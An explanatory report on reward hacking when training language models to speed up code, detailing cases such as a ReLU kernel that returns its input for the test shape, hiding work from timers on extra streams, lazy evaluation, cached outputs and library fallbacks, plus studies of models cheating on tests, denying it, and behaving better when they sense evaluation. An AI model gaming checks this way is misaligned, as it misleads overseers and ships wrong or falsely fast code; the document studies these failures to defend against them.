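# Preventing reward hacking in reinforcement learning for code optimization through formal equivalence checking

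## How training for faster code works and where tests let it down

Code optimization means rewriting a program so that it runs faster but still computes the same results. Compilers, the tools that translate source code into machine instructions, have done this automatically for decades, mostly by applying rules that engineers wrote in advance. A large language model isn't limited to a fixed list of rules. It can propose a new algorithm, memory layout or sequence of assembly instructions, and some of these run faster than the compiler's output. Much of the current work is on GPU kernels, which are programs that run on a graphics processor across many parallel threads and do most of the arithmetic in modern machine learning.

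Developers train models to speed up code through reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts and each update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score, or reward, usually depends on the new code's speed, provided the code first passes some tests. But tests cover only some inputs, and code that computes the wrong thing on all the others can be very fast. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without achieving what the designers wanted. Formal equivalence checking, a proposed remedy for this kind of reward hacking, replaces the tests with a mathematical proof that the old and new programs give the same results on every valid input.

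### One training step

A training step starts with a reference program, the original whose behaviour the faster version must preserve. The model receives the program's text and a request for a faster version, then writes several candidates. The surrounding code, called an evaluation harness, runs each candidate, compares its output with the reference program's and measures its running time.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained an open 32-billion-parameter model to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its GPUs. The reference programs were short pieces of PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library. In the simpler of their two set-ups the model writes 16 candidates per task. The harness checks that each one really is CUDA code and does not just call PyTorch, compiles it, runs it on random inputs and compares the outputs. It times only the candidates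 whose outputs match. A candidate that fails anywhere scores 0, and one that survives scores 0.3 plus its speedup. The speedup is

$$u = \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{candidate}}}$$

so a candidate that needs half the time has u = 2.

The small bonus for correctness is a local choice. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, use the plainest version of the reward, for a model that rewrites assembly code which the gcc compiler has already optimized at its highest setting:

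$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the candidate fails any test} \\ u & \text{if it passes all of them} \end{cases}$$

The reward gives no partial credit. Training with it raised the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed their tests from 61.4% to 95.0%, and the average speedup from 1.10 to 1.46. So the method works, at least when correctness is measured by the test suite, as it was here.

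The all-or-nothing gate prevents a fast wrong program from outscoring a slow correct one, which can happen when the reward is a sum of correctness and speed. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, compared many ways of combining the two signals on competitive-programming problems. When they simply rewarded lower total running time, a score that counts only programs that are both correct and reasonably fast rose by 15%, but correctness alone fell by 2 to 4%.

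Once every candidate has a score, the model is updated, in most current systems by a policy-gradient method ("policy" means the model in training). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes these methods as multiplying the direction in which to nudge the model's parameters to make a given output more likely by a number for how good that output was. A positive number makes the output more likely next time, and a negative number makes it less likely.

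Good compared with what, though? An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced a cheaper answer called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same task, and each answer competes with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

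Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and A_i is its advantage, the number that multiplies the nudge. Every token of the answer gets the same advantage. The method also limits how far a single update can move the model, but its main feature is the comparison within the group. Both systems above used GRPO. The rewards are the update's only measure of how good an answer is, so if the harness gives a bad kernel a high reward, the model learns to write kernels like it.

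### A kernel that does nothing

ReLU, one of the simplest operations in a neural network, computes max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It is one of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for models that write kernels. The test input for this task is a 4,096 by 393,216 matrix of random numbers, all between 0 and 1.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, a hardened version of the benchmark, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a candidate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for this task. If the input's shape is exactly 4,096 by 393,216, the candidate returns the input unchanged, and for any other shape it runs a correct ReLU kernel. The test inputs are between 0 and 1, where the ReLU of x is x, so every output matches the reference program's. Returning the input requires no reading or writing of the data, so the candidate finishes almost at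 once. The standard harness passed it and recorded a 374-fold speedup.

Put x = -1 anywhere in the matrix and the shortcut is exposed. The reference program returns 0 there, the candidate returns -1.

A single run of this test compares about 1.6 billion numbers, and all of them agree. Drawing a billion more from the same range would not change the result, and neither would trying other matrix sizes, because the shape check sends those to the correct kernel. Zhang and colleagues interpret that check as a sign of deliberate gaming, which seems fair, though intent doesn't affect the score.

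GPT-5.5 wrote this kernel in an evaluation, not during training. But the same tasks are also used for training. Baronio and colleagues trained a model on 180 KernelBench problems. Their formula would give a kernel with u = 374 a reward of 374.3, while a legitimate kernel that matches PyTorch's speed would get 1.3.

### Why a passed test means less under training

*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can show the presence of errors but never their absence. Even a function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. Wei and colleagues say that the goal is agreement on all inputs, and acknowledge that they substitute a finite test set. Their tests are good by the usual standards, executing 96.2% of the lines in the programs. But line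 coverage would not have helped with ReLU, because the reference program is a single line that any input covers.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) describes the standard check for GPU kernels as running a few random inputs at one fixed shape and accepting the kernel if its output is close to the reference. Shah and Shrestha re-examined 2,638 kernels that one public system had accepted and found that 39.5% failed in ways that rounding could not explain. Most of those failures involve infinities and "not a number" values, which some users will never encounter. Without that category, the failure rate is 8.7%, or 229 kernels.

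In ordinary software, a gap in the tests may hide a mistake, but the programmer gains nothing by putting one there. When training rewards speed, a candidate program can earn more reward by skipping work that no test exercises, because the easiest way to make a program faster is to have it do less. Errors then concentrate on the inputs the tests don't cover instead of being scattered at random.

GRPO then reinforces whichever candidates score above the group's average, including shortcuts. Suppose that 15 of 16 candidates for the ReLU task are correct kernels that all run at the reference program's speed, and one is the shortcut. The formula gives the shortcut an advantage of about +3.87 and each correct kernel about -0.26, so the update makes correct kernels less likely. The 374 hardly matters here, because 15 equal scores and one higher score produce the same advantages whatever the gap.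 The outcome is no better when the task is too hard and the other 15 candidates all score zero. Baronio and colleagues saw this with smaller models: when a model cannot write a correct kernel, hacked kernels are probably the only ones to get any reward, and the normalization reinforces them disproportionately. Their main remedy was to start from a stronger model, which makes correct kernels more common, but shortcuts can still pass the tests.

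Generating many programs makes it more likely that training will reinforce a shortcut. Kevin's final training run produced 512 kernels per step for 40 steps, and a shortcut has to appear only once to be reinforced. Wei and colleagues hide the test inputs from the model, which removes the easiest route to a shortcut, but any shortcut that still passes the tests is rewarded.

### What a proof would have to establish

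The tests are a proxy for *equivalence*. Two programs f and f′ are equivalent if f(x) = f′(x) for every valid input x. Most uses of formal proof require someone to first write a precise specification of what the program should do, which is hard and error-prone. Ye and colleagues point out that optimization has an advantage here because the reference program is the specification.

*Refinement* is a one-directional form of equivalence. Compilers need it because programming languages leave some situations, such as signed integer overflow in C, without any required result. This is called undefined behaviour. For a signed integer x, a C compiler may replace the test `x + 1 > x` with "true", because the two agree for every x except the largest, where the sum overflows and any result is allowed. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026), Alive2,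 a checker for the LLVM compiler's intermediate code, tests whether the new code produces the same result wherever the original is defined and adds no undefined behaviour of its own. Replacing "true" with `x + 1 > x` is not a refinement, because it adds undefined behaviour for the largest x.

A *counterexample* is a concrete input on which the reference program and the candidate behave differently, such as the -1 above. One counterexample is enough to reject the candidate, and anyone can confirm it by running both programs. If the check is for refinement, the reference program must also be defined on that input.

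An equivalence checker takes two programs and tries to prove them equivalent or find a counterexample. It is *sound* if every pair it accepts is equivalent under its model of the machine. *PEQcheck* (2021), a paper on a checker for parallelized code, describes soundness as never approving two inequivalent programs. A checker is *complete* if it accepts every equivalent pair. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a tool can be sound by rejecting every pair or complete by accepting every pair.

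An *inconclusive result* means that the checker neither proved the programs equivalent nor found a counterexample, often because time ran out. Tools differ in how much detail they report about such results. *PASDA* (2023) distinguishes eight verdicts, including "maybe equivalent", "unknown", "depth-limited" and "timeout". *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026), a checker for decompiled C code, has only two, "equivalent" and "unable to show equivalent". The second covers both wrong programs and correct ones that the checker could not prove equivalent.

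### Why no checker can always answer

Equivalence is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can correctly decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever halts. Given any program M, let P be a program that receives a whole number n, runs M for n steps, and returns 1 if M has halted by then and 0 if it has not. Let Q be the program that always returns 0. P and Q are equivalent exactly when M never halts, so a perfect equivalence checker could also decide whether any program halts.

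The result holds even for simple programs. *Tamarin* (2018) considers assembly programs that read two registers, write one, and have no other effects. Rice's theorem, a generalization of Turing's result, still rules out a decision procedure for them. If the inputs have a fixed size and both programs are certain to stop, trying every input would settle the question in principle, but this can take too long, as the 585-year figure above shows.

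Loops and recursion make equivalence hard to check, and every checker has to accept some limitation to deal with them, such as handling only certain kinds of programs. Older tools for finding the fastest short instruction sequence mostly worked on loop-free code. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) proves soundness and completeness for its checker, but the theorems depend on a procedure for deciding when two symbolic expressions are equal, and no tool could provide one for arbitrary programs.

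A checker can also limit its search. Alive2 unrolls each loop a limited number of times, so it misses errors that first appear in later iterations, and Dramko and colleagues therefore class the method as unsound. Other tools assume that each iteration of a loop in one program corresponds to an iteration of the matching loop in the other, take hints from the compiler or recorded runs, or use heuristics suited to the programs being compared. When none of these methods works, a sound checker has to stop without an answer.

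These compromises have unequal consequences for training. If a checker accepts an incorrect rewrite, training reinforces the hack, just as it would with a weak test. If the checker fails to prove a correct one, the model gets no reward for it and may drift toward cautious rewrites that are easy to prove. Ye and colleagues note that a failed proof does not show whether the rewrite is wrong or the proof is merely unfinished.

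### What else the reward depends on

Suppose the checker were perfect. The reward would then be

$$R = [\text{candidate is equivalent to reference}] \times \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{candidate}}}$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise. A model can profit from an error in any of the three parts: the meaning of the candidate, the measurement of its time, and the choice of the reference program. Equivalence checking deals with the bracket. It has no bearing on the fraction.

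Timing is unreliable even when nobody cheats. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment that timed 500 pairs of identical programs. The average apparent speedup was 1.12, and in the top 5% it reached 1.91. Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged code on the machines used for training, and its rank among human solutions moved by 41 percentile points on average. Noise like this rewards lucky timings. A correct program can also get a false time by interfering with the measurement, for instance by returning before its work is finished.

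Speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the candidate's, so a slow reference makes every candidate look better. KernelBench ran PyTorch with a default setting that leaves the GPU's dedicated matrix-multiplication units idle for 32-bit numbers. One line of configuration turns them on, though it slightly reduces precision. When Zhang and colleagues turned them on for the reference programs, GPT-5.5's average speedup on tasks that chain several operations fell from 1.67 to 0.88, which means its kernels were slower on average than the reference.

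*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) also separates correct output from accurate timing, but its remaining category is whether the candidate does the work in the way the task requires. A task may require a hand-written matrix multiplication, and a candidate that calls Nvidia's library instead still returns the right numbers in an accurately measured time. Whether this counts as cheating depends on the task's rules. One task can forbid a library call for adding two matrices while another allows the same call, so comparing outputs cannot settle the question. As with a slow reference program, the answer depends on what the task's designers meant to reward.

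A badly chosen reference program can undermine a correct equivalence proof. In three KernelBench tasks, the reference program always returns zeros. One of them multiplies matrices, takes the maximum of each row, subtracts the mean of what remains in that row, and applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. After the maximum, each row holds a single number, which equals its own mean, so the subtraction always gives 0, and the GELU of 0 is 0. The other two tasks reduce to zero in similar ways. A candidate that skips the computation and returns zeros can achieve a speedup of 30 to 200 times, and a sound checker would be right to accept it.

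## Documented cases of gamed speed rewards

In February 2025 the Nvidia-backed start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that translated PyTorch programs into CUDA kernels and repeatedly rewrote them to run faster. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times over plain PyTorch. Users on X soon tried the system's output. One measured a threefold slowdown, as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* recounts, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed to a subtle error in the original code.

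Sakana's system used evolutionary optimization, in which language models propose many variants of a program, software scores them, and the best become the starting point for the next round. A false score in such a search affects which kernels are kept, but doesn't alter the model. Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces a post in which Sakana credited an outside reader, main_horse, with showing that the system had cheated. Sakana wrote that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

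Later cases are documented in more detail and differ in what the candidate program fakes. Some programs compute the wrong result. Others compute roughly the right result in lower-precision arithmetic, distort the timing measurement, or return correct results without doing the assigned task, usually by calling an existing library instead of writing a kernel. Requiring a proof of equivalence would stop only the programs that compute the wrong result and, depending on how the checker treats rounding, those that use lower-precision arithmetic.

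### Wrong results that pass the check

A bug in KernelBench's harness allowed incorrect kernels to pass its correctness check. Baronio and colleagues found it while preparing the tasks for Kevin. The harness ran the reference program immediately before the candidate, which could receive the same block of memory for its output, with the reference program's answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the output would then pass, because the old answer filled in the rest. They fixed the bug by running the candidate first. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's maintainers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists a more extreme version among the common hacks, in which the kernel does nothing and the whole answer is left over from the reference program.

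Other wrong results arose during reinforcement learning. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model to speed up KernelBench tasks, with the measured speedup as the reward. They compared each candidate with the reference program on 1,000 random inputs because they considered the five used in earlier work too few. The model still learned to produce wrong programs that scored well. Some reduced sizes that the task fixes, such as the number of examples in a batch, so they had less to compute.

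Other candidates cached their outputs by the input's memory address. When a new input occupied the same address as an earlier one, the candidate returned the old output. In a few cases, the old output still passed the comparison with the reference program because it was within the small difference allowed at each position for rounding.

A wrong kernel can also earn a high score without an obvious trick. In January 2026, the start-up Wafer described a kernel with an apparent 104-fold speedup. The kernel had overrun the GPU's small, fast shared memory and read whatever data lay beyond it, yet its output passed the usual comparison. Wafer caught the error by running the kernel repeatedly and checking whether the outputs matched bit for bit. They didn't, because the stray data changed between runs. A newer version of AMD's GPU software blocks such a kernel from launching, while the older version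 let it fail silently.

The word "hack" hardly fits this case, but training would reinforce the overrun exactly as it would a deliberate shortcut.

An equivalence checker should reject every program described so far, since each gives a wrong result on some valid input. Wafer's kernel is the least certain to be rejected, because its arithmetic may have been correct as written. A checker would catch the error only if its model of the machine included the limit on shared memory.

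### Misleading the clock

The hack that earned the most reward in CUDA-L1's training left the output correct. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and a program can use several at once. KernelBench's timer measured the time between a start marker and an end marker on the main stream. The model learned to write kernels that created more streams and did their computing there, where the timer did not register it. In the initial version of the system, 82 of the 250 generated kernels (32.8%) did this without running any faster than before, and the overall speedup was measured at 18 times.

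After repairing the timer and adding other safeguards, Li and colleagues reported an average speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. The 1,000 test inputs had not exposed the timing problem because the outputs were correct. Li and colleagues add that finding such behaviour often takes careful human inspection.

GitHub users noticed a further type that the researchers had not found, lazy evaluation, in which the candidate returns a placeholder instead of a result. The placeholder stores the inputs and runs the computation only when its values are read. This first happens when the harness compares outputs, after the timer has stopped, so the full computation runs correctly but isn't timed.

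Very large speedups can be legitimate. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. The reference program builds the full diagonal matrix, which is almost all zeros, and performs a complete matrix multiplication. CUDA-L1's version multiplies each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry and runs 64 times faster. For matrices of sizes N × N and N × M, this reduces the work from about N²M multiplications to NM, and the result is the same for any input of finite numbers. Speed rewards are meant to produce rewrites like this, and a reviewer who rejected every speedup above, say, 20 times would have discarded it.

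Human participants in open competitions and their coding agents have also gamed speed rewards. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) describes GPU-kernel contests in which anyone can read the evaluation code. Several exploits got past the verifier, including some that manipulated the timer and some that produced scores no physical chip could achieve.

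### Nvidia's counts and the question of precision

Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest tally of gamed submissions. The team collected 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models and assigned a group of agents to each one. The agents worked in rounds, and each new cohort could build on the valid solutions so far. The fastest surviving kernel for each problem became the baseline for scoring later entries. As at Sakana, the agents used finished models to search for solutions, and no model was trained.

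A combination of runtime checks and a language model that read the source code flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| What the submission did | Number | Share of all submissions | What it gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed in lower precision, then converted the result back | 259 | 6.4% | Precision |
| Overrode the functions that report elapsed time | 134 | 3.3% | Time measurement |
| Hid work from the timer on another stream | 100 | 2.5% | Time measurement |
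| Replayed outputs cached during the correctness check | 67 | 1.6% | Time measurement |
| Other, such as work in background threads or skipped after the first check | 29 | 0.7% | Mostly time measurement |
| All flagged submissions | 589 | 14.5% | |

More than half of the flagged submissions attacked the measurement of time. This count includes cached outputs, because Nvidia's timing loop repeated the same computation, so the stored answer was normally correct and the candidate falsified the time needed to produce it. Cached outputs could arguably be classified as incorrect programs instead, like the ones in CUDA-L1, since a candidate that stores an answer and later returns it for a different input is wrong.

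These figures include only the cases that the checks caught. Some submissions seem to have been built to escape review, because they carried compiled machine code disguised as text, which a reader of the source could not inspect. A few of the flagged kernels, however, may have been accidents. One used a feature that records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it. The kernel wrote correct results to the output during the recording pass, but the recording captured nothing, so every timed replay was empty and finished almost at once. Lin and colleagues class this as a particularly sophisticated exploit, but it happened because two software libraries used different streams, a mistake that a careful engineer could have made without doubting the result.

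Lower precision, the largest category, is also the hardest to judge. Typically, the task uses 32-bit numbers, but the candidate computes in 16 bits and converts the answer back. The speedup is real, because 16-bit numbers need half the memory traffic and GPUs multiply them much faster, but the answer is slightly wrong. The tolerance of the comparison determines how much error is allowed, and common tolerances allow plenty. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) accepts a candidate if every number in its output differs from the reference by less than 0.001. Rounding a number between 1 and 2 to the usual 16-bit format changes it by at most about 0.0005, so a single such rounding step always passes. Over a long sum, the errors may accumulate or cancel, depending on the inputs.

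Lin and colleagues allow conversion to lower precision if the input and output formats match the task and the result meets a tight tolerance, since they accept that some problems don't need all 32 bits. This rule seems sensible, but it means that whether the 259 cases count as hacks or legitimate optimizations depends partly on the configured tolerance.

The table has no row for candidates that call an existing library, because Nvidia's rules permit such calls. After a trial run in which an agent got high speedups by exploiting ambiguities, Lin and colleagues had also removed problems whose wording left a loophole. Both choices lower the count of one type of gaming that is prominent elsewhere.

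### Correct output without the work

Tasks for training a model to write kernels usually require the candidate to contain a new kernel and not to use PyTorch for the computation. Comparing outputs can't enforce these requirements.

Baronio and colleagues first tried a 7-billion-parameter model, before settling on a larger one, and it frequently copied the reference program into its answer. It also wrote a CUDA kernel that didn't work and wrapped it in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. In another case, it declared its own program to be an extension of the reference program and added nothing. Each of these returns the right output at about the reference program's speed, which earns 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 points under Kevin's formula, while a real attempt at optimization with a small error earns zero.

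The stronger 32-billion-parameter model that became Kevin gamed the reward less blatantly. Many of its tasks chain several operations, which it was supposed to fuse into one kernel so that intermediate results never travel to memory and back. In a typical task, a convolution followed by a ReLU, the convolution accounts for nearly all the computation. The model wrote a kernel for the operations that needed little computation and left the convolution to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues then gave zero reward to any answer containing PyTorch's own operators.

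Tehrani and colleagues, at the company Makora, met a wider range of such behaviour when they fine-tuned GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a language for GPU programming that is simpler than CUDA. Their reward for a correct kernel is

$$R = \sigma(1 + u - 1.8), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where u is the speedup over code from PyTorch's own compiler. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A correct candidate that only matches the compiler gets σ(0.2), or about 0.55, which is already more than half of the maximum. One that is twice as fast gets 0.77.

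Researchers identified six kinds of hack. In the simplest, the candidate program just called the existing PyTorch operator. Other candidates called the operator and then passed its result through a custom kernel that copied it unchanged. Some used custom kernels only for arithmetic that has no effect, such as adding zero or multiplying by one. Some ran a real kernel and discarded its output, and others defined a kernel but never called it. The sixth kind put an optimized branch behind a condition that was never met, so the existing operator always computed the result.

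Two or three of the six programs could be mistakes that happened to earn reward, such as a forgotten function call or a reversed condition. None of the six tampers with the clock or changes the output. All are equivalent to the reference, so a sound equivalence checker could accept every one.

Training with safeguards against these hacks still improved the model. Afterward, it wrote a correct kernel in a single attempt on 77.0% of problems, up from 43.7%, and beat PyTorch's compiler on 21.8%, up from 14.8%. Tehrani and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in speed partly to the reward, which gives only a weak incentive for speed.

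Some tasks require little work. The Stanford lab reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, re-examined KernelBench in early 2025 and removed 43 tasks with its quality filters. Some had outputs so close to zero that the difference was within the tolerance. Others reduced to a constant, like the tasks whose answer is always zero. For example, a softmax turns n numbers into n proportions that add up to 1, so their average is always 1/n. The Stanford lab later repaired most of the faulty tasks, but it kept some that METR had criticized, because real models contain similar operations.

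### Hacks in training and hacks in finished models

The cases from Kevin, CUDA-L1 and the GPT-5 fine-tuning occurred during reinforcement learning, while those from Sakana and Nvidia occurred in searches that did not update the models. A hack in a search or an evaluation produces one bad kernel and a false result in a table. In training, the model can also learn the hack and repeat it in later candidates.

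Baronio and colleagues attribute the hacking they saw to a shortage of legitimate solutions, which leaves GRPO little but hacks to reinforce. They also cite a general tendency for models to hack when a task exceeds their abilities. When legitimate solutions are common, GRPO can instead discourage hacking. For example, one of 16 candidates might copy the reference program and earn a reward of 1.3, while the other 15 are legitimate kernels that each run twice as fast as PyTorch and earn 2.3. The copy's advantage is then −3.87, so the update makes copying less likely.

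This supports their decision to switch to a stronger model. Tehrani and colleagues give a related reason for starting from GPT-5: training can't reinforce correct kernels unless the model already produces some. But CUDA-L1 shows that the argument applies only to hacks that earn less reward than legitimate solutions. A kernel that appears 18 times faster because it hides its work from the timer would outscore legitimate kernels, as would the ReLU shortcut. Using a more capable model doesn't remove that incentive, and may well make such hacks easier to find.

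Models can continue to game rewards after training. In 2025 METR reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering tasks. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent replication, some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often got their scores by exploiting the evaluation environment instead of doing the intended work. The replication reran the most hackable task, which was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model without changing the resulting model. In a later evaluation, GPT-5.5 wrote a shortcut for ReLU that returned its input unchanged.

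METR's tests did not update o3's weights, so the tendency must have come from earlier training. Reinforcement learning is the likely source. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports this by comparing two closely related DeepSeek models on identical tasks. The one that had reinforcement learning after its basic training exploited the environment substantially more often. Across all 13 models in the study, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. The DeepSeek comparison covers only two models, though, and the study's tasks include data processing and file reconstruction as well as performance.

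### Cheating rates in late 2026

The newest figures suggest that some developers have greatly reduced reward hacking. On December 1, 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a reward hacking test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models from those two companies had the seven lowest rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash hacked in 62.8% of cases. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

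The scenarios are general agent tasks, not kernel optimization. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low rate on these tasks may or may not carry over to a model optimizing code for speed.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in the summer of 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

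*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examines one of the low scorers most closely, but it is a quick study that peralice calls very tentative. It used honeypots, which are tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan had given the two models the same score. That difference is reason enough not to treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

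Then peralice took a honeypot on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added one line at the start of the instructions, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. So part of the improvement on tests may come from the model recognizing that it is being tested. If so, a low cheating rate on planted opportunities would be weak evidence of how the model treats flaws that nobody planted.

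In one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 had to speed up a graph-matching routine in NetworkX, a Python library, and the grader had known weaknesses. To keep the goal from being too easy, peralice raised the target speed. Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the function the grader was timing and tailored many of its optimizations to the test data. In peralice's judgement, it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

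## What stronger tests and code screening catch and miss

Developers who discover a hack usually start by repairing the harness, adding test inputs, banning certain function calls or having a language model read the code. These defences work on programs in any language and don't require a mathematical model of the GPU. Formal checking has to work better than they do to justify the extra work it takes.

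### More random inputs

For CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues raised the number of random test inputs from five to 1,000. Suppose a candidate is wrong on a fraction p of the inputs that the test generator can produce. The chance that n independent tests all miss the error is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an error affects 1% of inputs, five tests miss it 95% of the time, while 1,000 tests miss it about four times in 100,000. If it affects one input in a million, 1,000 tests still miss it 99.9% of the time.

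The formula covers only inputs that the generator can produce. For GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut, which fails only on negative numbers, p is zero.

Li and colleagues also took care over timing. Each candidate had a GPU to itself and ran alternately with the reference program, in random order, for 30 minutes. If the speedup exceeded 3, or was more than twice the previous record, they repeated the measurement on a second GPU and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10%. These checks did not catch the trick of hiding work on extra streams, because repetition removes noise but not a timing error that occurs on every GPU. Changing the timing code to wait for every stream to finish stopped the trick.

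### Hidden tests with different values

Testing on a different kind of input can catch errors that more inputs of the same kind never would. KernelBench-Verified, which Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford released in July 2026, requires each candidate to pass on four versions of the usual input: unchanged, multiplied by 3, by 0.01, and by -1. Large values expose overflow and accumulated rounding errors, tiny values expose faults near zero, and negative values expose shortcuts like the one for ReLU. The negated inputs caught the most failures.

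The tests deliberately keep the input's shape fixed, because fast GPU code often has sizes built into it. One GPT-5.5 kernel, which runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, loops over exactly 64 channels so that the compiler can unroll the loop. Tests at other sizes could reject such a kernel for a legitimate optimization. They would also have missed the ReLU shortcut.

Under the new protocol, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. The hidden tests account for the smaller part of that drop, and the rest comes from letting the reference program use the GPU's matrix-multiplication units. On tasks that chain several operations, the faster reference had already cut the average to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85. The tests had a larger effect on single operations, where they reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster reference took it to 0.90. Many single operations,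 such as ReLU, involve no matrix multiplication, so the matrix units don't speed up the reference there, and shortcuts are also easiest to find.

Zhang and colleagues also counted the tasks each change affected. They counted a task as affected by the faster reference if at least one of seven models lost at least half its speedup, and as affected by the hidden tests if at least one model's kernel passed the standard test but failed a hidden one.

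| Tasks | Faster reference only | Hidden tests only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations (100) | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| Chains of operations (100) | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| Full models (50) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| All (250) | 53 (21.2%) | 29 (11.6%) | 6 (2.4%) | 162 (64.8%) |

The 11.6% pools the failures of seven models and includes numerical mistakes, so it is not a rate of cheating. One GPT-5.5 kernel, for instance, computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is mathematically correct, but it subtracts two nearly equal numbers and can lose most of its accuracy. The error stayed below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large. This looks like an ordinary bug, but a speed reward would still reinforce it because the formula needs fewer passes over the data.

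With the hidden tests still in place, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on the chained tasks in a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the matrix units by default. The 0.88 result therefore doesn't show that the model is unable to write fast kernels.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that four fixed transformations are easy to anticipate. A ReLU shortcut could check the first number in the matrix, return the input unchanged if it is positive, and otherwise run a real kernel. It would pass all four tests, because each test matrix contains numbers of only one sign. It would also keep most of its speed, because the harness times only the original, positive input. A test matrix with mixed signs would catch this shortcut, but another shortcut could check for a different property of the test inputs.

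Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which hidden tests it failed could learn to satisfy those tests without fixing the bug. Reinforcement learning gives similar feedback through the reward, even if the model never sees a test. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model read each kernel and write inputs aimed at its weak points, so that the tests change with each kernel.

### How close is close enough

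GPU kernels seldom match the reference program bit for bit, so the harness has to allow for rounding. KernelBench's usual rule accepts a number if

$$|\text{candidate} - \text{reference}| \le 10^{-4} + 10^{-4} \times |\text{reference}|$$

In the Microsoft Research study *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) audited the benchmark's tests and found that this rule produces both false positives and false negatives.

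Their main example is softmax, which turns a row of numbers x into proportions:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The test uses rows of N = 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1, so each exponential is between 1 and e, about 2.72. The sum in the denominator is at least N, so no correct output can exceed e/N, or about 7 × 10⁻⁶. The rule tolerates errors of 10⁻⁴, more than ten times the largest correct output, so a kernel that fills the output with zeros passes.

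Kernels with more ordinary bugs also pass the test. Martínez and Sorensen found that it accepted one that skipped half the output positions, another that stored every value one place too far to the right, and a third that lacked a barrier to stop threads from reading data before other threads had written it. Nvidia's Racecheck tool flagged the missing barrier, but it also reported such races in Nvidia's own matrix-multiplication kernels, which suggests that it raises false alarms on heavily optimized code.

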